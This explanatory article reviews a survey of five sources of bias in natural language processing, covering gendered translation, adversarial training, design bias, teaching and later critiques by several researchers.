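The Turkish pronoun "o" can mean "he" or "she". Hovy and Prabhumoye describe a tool that translates "O bir doktor, o bir hemşire" (one person is a doctor, another is a nurse) with a male doctor and a female nurse. Nothing in the sentence indicates either person's gender, but the tool assigns one because it always produces a translation. Hovy and Prabhumoye would prefer a system to report that it cannot translate the sentence. That seems stricter than necessary, since a tool could show both versions and let the user choose.

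Havinga's results suggest that it helps to give models an explicit option not to guess. When the task about children's phrases included the option "can't tell", four of the six models chose it every time and a fifth chose it 92 per cent of the time.

Acting only on confident answers worked less well. Havinga asked models questions about two people that the text did not answer, with "unknown" as an option. Perplexity's model named one of the people 43 times, and 81 per cent of those answers fitted a gender stereotype. A confidence threshold removed 27 of the 43, but all 16 that remained were stereotyped. The stereotyped share also rose in two other models and fell in one. A threshold can therefore reduce the number of stereotyped answers while increasing their share of the answers that remain.

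### Testing and adversarial training

An average can hide a system's poor performance for one group. If a system is right for 90 per cent of 900 users and 60 per cent of another 100, its overall accuracy is still 87 per cent. The survey therefore recommends reporting results for each group. Even group results may be too coarse, since *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) found differences between combined subgroups that one of its summary measures missed.

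Hovy and Prabhumoye also recommend behavioural test suites, collections of cases designed to reveal a particular fault. One such test compares sentences that differ only in a pronoun. In an example on Hovy's slides, a program that scores emotion gave "He made me feel afraid" 0.64 and "She made me feel afraid" 0.48. These suites are better at finding faults than at choosing between systems. *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (2026) applied ten tests to ten leading models, and the rankings differed from test to test.

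Adversarial training tries to stop a model from using information about the author in the first place. Li, Baldwin and Cohn (2018), in *Towards Robust and Privacy-preserving Text Representations*, trained a model on its main task while additional classifiers tried to guess traits such as the author's age and gender from its internal numbers. Training normally changes those numbers so that guesses improve. For the author's traits, Li and colleagues reversed the change, so the numbers became less useful for guessing them. Hovy's slides give these accuracies:

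| Authors | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Over 45 | 91.4% | 92.3% |
| Under 35 | 89.9% | 92.0% |
| Writers of African American English | 71.7% | 77.0% |

The age gap fell from 1.5 to 0.3 points without a loss for older authors. The gap for African American English narrowed but was still about 15 points. Shah and colleagues cite Elazar and Goldberg's *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (2018) for the finding that traces of authors' traits remain after such training, much as gender remained in the corrected embeddings.

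### Choosing what to study

Most of these experiments used English, which is itself an example of design bias. English has plenty of data and tools, so researchers can easily test ideas on it, and their work produces more English data. A random sample of tweets from 2013 contained 31 languages. About two-thirds of them had no treebank, a collection of sentences with their grammar marked, although many had millions of speakers. The Universal Dependencies project has since filled much of that gap, but Hovy and Prabhumoye reported in 2021 that most conferences still focused on well-resourced languages.

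Commercial incentives add to this, because English is by far the biggest market for language tools. Familiarity does too, because people tend to judge things they can easily recall as more important, a habit psychologists call the availability heuristic. Researchers who constantly read about English may come to treat it as the default, although its grammar is unusual among the world's languages.

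The choice of language can also shape methods. For years, many systems relied on n-grams, short sequences of words that a program counts to predict the next word. This method suits English, where words have few forms. Finnish expresses "in the house" and "out of the house" as single words, *talossa* and *talosta*, so each form is rarer and the counts are less reliable. Hovy and Prabhumoye doubt that n-grams would have become so dominant if the field had developed around Finnish or German.

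Coverage is unequal within English too. In his slides, Hovy compares New York, with 8.5 million people, to Lagos, with 16 million, to show how research favours American over Nigerian English.

Tests for bias have the same problem. Abdullah X notes that they have mostly covered social categories common in the United States and Western Europe. Newer tests cover caste and region in India, stereotypes in Bangla, and, since 2026, Goan identities in English and Konkani. Translating an American test would not be enough, because it would have no category for the social status a surname carries in Chile.

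The survey attributes part of the skew to research groups whose members do not reflect the people who use their systems. It also cites pressure to publish, which leaves researchers little time to consider *dual use*, the possibility that someone will use a tool built for harmless purposes to cause harm. For instance, a program that guesses an author's age and gender can reveal a fault in translation software, but it could also help a government profile anonymous critics.

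Hovy and Prabhumoye approach such risks through the philosopher Ibo van de Poel's suggestion to treat new technology as a large social experiment. Medical researchers must limit harm to their subjects, obtain informed consent and protect vulnerable people. In his slides, Hovy turns these duties into questions for developers, such as whether the subjects know they are in the experiment and whether they can opt out. A job applicant screened by a hiring program could often answer no to both. Hovy and Prabhumoye concede that not all of the medical rules carry over easily.

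Its practical remedies are modest:

- Researchers should name the language they studied, "even if it is English", as the linguist Emily Bender has urged.
- They should ask whether they would have chosen the topic if the data had been harder to get, and whether the result would hold in another language.
- Conferences can require a section on ethics and review papers for possible harm.
- Researchers can plan projects together with the communities concerned. The survey's example is Steven Bird's 2020 proposal for open discussions with Indigenous communities about language technology.

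These steps make a narrow choice more visible, but the survey gives no evidence of how often they change it.

### Does design bias fit the definition?

Selection bias, label bias and overamplification each have a formula that compares two distributions, but design bias has no formula. Semantic bias has only a symbol for the embedding's internal numbers, and Shah and colleagues say it acts indirectly, by creating other biases.

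Some cases of design bias still fit the survey's definition of predictive bias. If a team builds a tagger from American texts and a company uses it in Lagos, the tagger will probably make more mistakes there. The immediate cause of this error disparity is selection bias, which results from the team's decision to use American texts.

Other cases do not fit. If nobody builds a tagger for a language, there are no predictions to compare. Counting the missing tool as an error for every speaker would make the formula measure a lack of investment. A profiling program could be equally accurate for every group and match its designers' ideal distribution exactly. It would then have no predictive bias, even if its use were harmful. Shah and colleagues themselves warn against conflating bias with ethics, which covers more.

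Design bias therefore contributes to the other four sources, and the term also covers harms outside the definition. It affects the definition too, because choosing the ideal distribution is a design decision. The formulas take that choice as given, so a mistake in it would not show up in their results.

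## How has the survey been used, and what do critics say about sorting bias by source?

### In the classroom

The survey's list is easy to teach because it fits on one slide. Hovy's own lecture opens with a slide that says "It's not just data", and its take-home points name all five sources. The lecture's summary table omits representations. It may be older than the rest of the lecture, since three of its four problems (exclusion, overgeneralization and exposure) come from the 2016 paper, which had no entry for embeddings. The table covers models that guess too confidently, but it also omits models that exaggerate differences.

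Karën Fort covers research design first in *Fairness in NLP*, her slides for a master's course in Nancy, France, although the survey lists it last among its five sources of bias. Just before introducing the survey, she asks students to plan how to extract the gender of a health forum's users from their posts, an exercise she credits to the researcher Aurélie Névéol. The students have no data or model yet, so they can only make design decisions, such as which genders to allow and whether to ask the users for consent. Fort then asks who takes part in such decisions and how much power designers, funders and users have.

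For annotation, Fort's students label the players in a football report that mentions Bayern Munich's captain, who is neither playing nor a substitute. He should not be labelled if the labels are for a match summary, but another application might need him labelled. An annotator can therefore choose a "wrong" label because nobody explained what the labels were for. Fort also takes the course beyond English, with 1,677 French and English sentence pairs for testing language models, such as "Women can't drive" and "Men can't drive".

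At Columbia University, Nick Deas begins his slide deck *Bias, Fairness, & Privacy* with a taxonomy of harms, then covers the five sources on one of its 80 slides. Students therefore ask what a system does to people before they ask which step caused the harm.

These slides show that lecturers can fit the list into quite different courses, but not how many other people teach it, whether students remember it, or whether it leads anyone to build a better system. Hovy's slides are especially weak evidence of the survey's influence because he co-wrote it.

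### In later research

Researchers who adopt the list often change it. Laricheva, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Scoping review on natural language processing applications in counselling and psychotherapy*, used it as their framework for reviewing 41 articles. Only ten raised the possibility of bias, and six of those discussed label bias. In one case, raters of therapists' skills could see information about the therapists, and the researchers suspected that some raters had favoured therapists from well-known health centres. Only six of the 41 articles gave the demographics of their sample, so readers of the other 35 have little chance of spotting selection bias.

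Laricheva and colleagues also redefine research design bias as using a system outside the context its developers built it for. In the survey, the term refers to researchers' choices of language, topic, data and method. The new definition places the problem after a system's release instead of before the system exists, perhaps because reviewers of therapy tools needed a name for problems at that stage.

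Mikołajczyk-Bareła and Grochowski (2023), in *A survey on bias in machine learning research*, call the five-source survey concise but incomplete. They describe more than forty sources in six stages, from reading earlier literature to publishing results. Their list includes problems that a team using the shorter one could easily miss, such as researchers overlooking papers in foreign languages, but it would be much harder to remember.

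Mikołajczyk-Bareła and Grochowski also define bias differently. They treat it as a systematic error, so an accurately measured difference between groups is not bias, however unfair. If 20 per cent of a country's programmers are women and a system predicts exactly that share, they would find no bias. Under the definition from Shah and colleagues, the system is unbiased only if its designers chose 20 per cent as their ideal.

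Sometimes the list is only background. *An LLM-based methodology for the automatic detection of bias* (Salas-Jimenez, Ojeda-Trueba and colleagues, 2026) describes the five sources as "types" of bias, then uses a different scheme to label its own data, a Spanish translation of about 4,000 pairs of biased and neutral sentences from Wikipedia. The labels cover slanted wording, hints that a claim is true or doubtful, and assumptions about groups of people. "How should men interact in society?" falls in the last category because it treats all people as men. These labels describe bias in a sentence without identifying where in a pipeline it arose, whereas the five sources describe how a system comes to treat people differently.

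In 2025 Hovy and Elisa Bassignana extended the concern with user groups to socioeconomic status. The survey's definition can treat status as another attribute A, but some of its remedies are less useful here. As with age, swapping a few words in existing texts would not add texts by the missing writers.

### Who is harmed?

In *Language (Technology) is Power* (2020), Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues reviewed 146 papers on bias in NLP. They wrote before Hovy and Prabhumoye's survey came out, so their criticism is of the kind of research it summarizes. They found that many papers called a system biased without explaining what was harmful about its behaviour, to whom and why. Some papers used "racial bias" for embeddings that placed African American names near unpleasant words, which concerns how text portrays people. Others used it for toxicity detectors that penalized African American writers,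 which concerns how a system treats authors.

Blodgett and colleagues distinguish *allocational harms*, where a system distributes resources or opportunities unfairly, from *representational harms*, where it demeans a group or ignores its existence. Thirty papers gave allocational harm as a motivation, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it. Much of the research on embeddings mentioned unfair hiring as a possible consequence without testing for it.

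The survey's formulas are open to a similar complaint. Suppose the hiring program makes six errors among 100 men and six among 100 women, but all the men's errors are wrong invitations and all the women's are wrong rejections. There is no error disparity, because each mistake counts equally. Comparing outcomes would reveal the problem, since the program would invite 36 men and 24 women when 30 of each were suitable. But neither formula reflects that a wrong invitation wastes an afternoon while a wrong rejection may deprive someone of a job.

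The same review contains the best reply to this criticism. Nearly all the papers it covered looked for bias in a system's predictions, and many also examined datasets, but few considered how researchers had defined the task, written the annotation guidelines or chosen the measure of success. The five sources direct attention to some of those neglected decisions. Blodgett and colleagues also found that surveys and frameworks often do name the people harmed.

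A team therefore needs to understand both the harm, to decide whether a disparity matters, and its source, to decide what to change. The team could most naturally combine the two when it chooses the ideal distribution, by writing down whom it wants to protect and why. Blodgett and colleagues would add that it should do this with the affected communities.

### Are the real causes social?

Elsafoury and Abercrombie (2023), in *On the Origins of Bias in NLP*, accept all five sources but argue that each has deeper social causes. The causes they name are a lack of context, creativity, accountability, diversity and public awareness. They draw on the sociologist Ruha Benjamin's idea of the "New Jim Code", technology that reproduces old discrimination while appearing objective.

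On label bias, the survey mentions bored or careless annotators and recommends models that give them less weight. Elsafoury and Abercrombie point out that annotators often earn so little that they have to work as fast as possible. A form may also offer only two genders, even when a text is about a non-binary person, and the annotator may have no way to report the problem to the task's designers. Such a model would count the resulting mistakes against the annotator, although better pay or a better form might prevent them.

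Hovy and Prabhumoye go too far in their stronger claim that removing bias from the pipeline would bring no real change without tackling the social problems. The taggers adapted to Twitter handled African American English much better than the newspaper tagger did, even though racism persisted. The survey also attributes all five sources to a lack of context, which is too broad an explanation to help a team decide which source to fix.

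Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, use an imagined example to show why that decision matters. A medical researcher finds that her program misses more heart attacks in women than in men, and adding more women's records improves it. A co-worker's program rates women as less suitable for jobs, so he adds more women's applications too. His program doesn't improve, because the new applications, like the old ones, are labeled with ratings by people who undervalue women.

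Shah and colleagues also reply that overamplification can arise without biased people or biased data. Suresh and Guttag describe related cases in which technical goals hurt small groups. For example, training that limits what a model reveals about individual examples protects privacy, but it also reduces the influence of under-represented groups, so the model performs worse for them. Making a model smaller can have a similar effect, because the model uses its limited capacity for the most common patterns. Social causes may still explain why a group is rare in the data, and people choose the technical goals, but a developer can cause this harm without being prejudiced.

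### Can language models avoid harmful bias?

Elsafoury and Abercrombie look for sources of bias outside the pipeline, while Resnik (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models*, blames the way language models learn. He compares three statements about nurses in the United States: a nurse is a healthcare worker, is likely to wear blue at work, and is likely to wear a dress to a formal occasion. The first is part of the word's meaning, while the other two happen to be true at present. Only the third would be an unacceptable basis for many decisions, such as guessing that a woman at a party is a nurse.

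A model that learns only by predicting text has the same kind of evidence for all three, which is how words occur together. Resnik argues that it therefore has no basis for separating acceptable patterns from harmful ones. The survey already names next-word prediction as a cause of semantic bias, but Resnik's conclusion is more pessimistic. If harmful patterns come from the same process that makes the model useful, developers cannot simply find and repair a faulty part.

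He doesn't think preference training solves this. It replaces biases learned from an enormous number of writers with biases learned from a much smaller number of raters. It also has to preserve what the model already knows. In simplified form, developers try to maximize

reward − β × distance from the original model

where β sets how strongly training holds the model back. If β is too small, the model may produce gibberish that happens to earn a high reward. If β is large, more of the original model survives, including its stereotypes. Resnik cites research by Hofmann and others (2024) in which models described African Americans positively when asked directly but still showed prejudice against their dialect.

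Resnik also proposes a formula for harmful bias:

B_h = D(P(o | r_f(a)) ‖ P(o | r_n(a)))⁻¹

Here o is the output and a is the input. The first distribution uses everything the model represents about the input, and the second leaves out information that it would be wrong to use. D measures the difference between them and is 0 when they are identical. The exponent −1 appears to be a mistake, because if removing gender from job applications has no effect on the model's decisions, D is 0 and the formula gives infinite bias. Without the exponent, the measure would rise as the forbidden information had more effect. Someone would still have to decide which information to forbid, just as someone has to choose the ideal distribution in the survey's definition.

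The argument does not depend on this formula, but it has other limits. Resnik acknowledges having no proof that models fail to learn the distinctions he describes. He also assumes a general-purpose model that learns from a huge, unsystematic collection of text, and accepts that his conclusion could change if those conditions did. He found surprisingly few systematic studies of real-world harm, as opposed to laboratory tests.

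His case is strong against anyone who promises a language model with no harmful bias, but weaker against efforts to reduce bias in a particular application. Retraining models to remove stereotypes narrowed most of the gaps that Arzaghi and colleagues measured, though it didn't remove them all.

### Can a general-purpose model be fair?

Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2025), in *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs*, reach a similar conclusion by asking how to define fairness for a large language model (LLM). One approach is to hide sensitive information. A bank can delete the "gender" column from a table of loan applicants, but running text has no such column. In their example sentence, a woman called Alice finds a trip to South America easy because of her childhood in Portugal. Deleting "Portugal" makes the sentence ungrammatical, and replacing it with "a country" removes the reason the trip was easy.

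Another approach is to compare groups, as the survey does. This comparison requires a particular task and population, but a chatbot may help with a loan application, an email and a medical question on the same day. Gender perhaps should not influence the loan, though it may be essential to the medical answer. Removing information about gender from the whole model to make one use fair could make another worse.

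The number of checks also grows quickly. Five attributes with three groups each give 3⁵ = 243 combined groups. Testing each in 100 uses would take 24,300 checks, and a developer would need to choose an ideal result for every one.

Anthis and colleagues note that a system built from two models can fail a fairness standard that each model meets on its own. This matters, for instance, for chatbots that pass a request to an image generator.

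The survey's framework can accommodate much of this criticism because it already defines bias relative to a use. Its formula for outcome disparity requires an outcome Y and an ideal distribution P, and a general-purpose chatbot has no single Y. There is therefore no complete answer to "Is this chatbot biased?", but there is one to "Does it reject more suitable women than suitable men when it screens these applications?" Anthis and colleagues also recommend testing models in specific contexts, and they suggest using AI to help with the many cases that people could not check by hand. They did not derive their claims mathematically, and they acknowledge that a new definition of fairness might avoid the problems.

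### Where do preference training, prompts and deployment belong?

Preference training involves several of the five sources. Raters who compare answers are annotators, so their systematic misjudgements are label bias. Choosing prompts from too narrow a group of users is selection bias. The algorithm that learns from the ratings may amplify these biases, and the instructions to raters are part of the research design. The list still applies, but a team has to go through it again for this stage.

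The boundary between representations and models is less clear than it was in 2021. In his lecture, Hovy classifies as semantic bias a finding that 4.5 per cent of the sentence completions in one set of tests contained a hurtful word. Developers usually fed embeddings into another program, whereas a completed sentence can be the finished product. A chatbot learns its representations and its predictions together, so developers may be unable to tell which of the two a stereotype came from.

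A *system prompt*, the instructions that a company gives a chatbot before the user's first message, fits poorly into the survey's five categories. It can change how the chatbot treats people without changing the training data, labels or model. Research design is the closest match, because someone chose the wording. But the survey uses that term mainly for choices about what to study and how, whereas a company can rewrite a prompt at any time after release, and users can add their own instructions. Anthis and colleagues warn that long interactions may amplify small biases, though they say researchers still need to test this.

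Suresh and Guttag's list can accommodate more such problems. The first version, *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, listed six sources of harm, and the final 2021 version added learning bias. Their terms match the survey's only approximately.

| Suresh and Guttag's source | When it arises | Closest match in the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Historical bias | Accurate data reflects a world that leads to harmful results | Semantic bias |
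| Representation bias | The data includes too few people from some groups | Selection bias |
| Measurement bias | A label or other measurement is a poor stand-in for what it should capture | Label bias, in part |
| Aggregation bias | One model serves groups that need different treatment | No separate source |
| Learning bias | Modelling choices widen gaps in performance | Overamplification |
| Evaluation bias | The test data differs from the people who will use the system | Design bias, in part |
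| Deployment bias | People use a system differently from how its developers intended | Design bias, in part |

The names for sources of bias can mislead because different papers use the same name for different things. Suresh and Guttag use "representation bias" for people missing from the data, while Elsafoury and Abercrombie use it for stereotypes in a language model.

The separate entry for deployment is the most useful addition. Suresh and Guttag describe the final decision as the result of a function h, which combines the model's prediction with other information and human judgement. h may be unfair even if the prediction is fair. Suppose the hiring program invites 30 men and 30 women, as its designers intended, and a recruiter then invites ten more men and two more women from the rejected applications. The company ends up inviting 40 men and 32 women, although the program has no outcome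 disparity. The company would have to examine how the recruiter uses the program's results, since more training data would not help.

Their list also omits some things, such as a separate entry for the choice of which languages to study, a central concern of the survey. They decline to give a checklist of remedies because it might suggest that a complete set of solutions exists. Hovy and Prabhumoye's table is easier to act on, but it could give the same impression.

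Any list of bias sources is hard for people outside a company to apply to its systems. In February 2024, users found that Google's Gemini produced racially diverse images of people in historical settings where almost everyone had been a white man. Anthis and colleagues note that outsiders lacked information about how the system had generated the images. Without it, they could not trace the result to the training data, preference training or hidden instructions.
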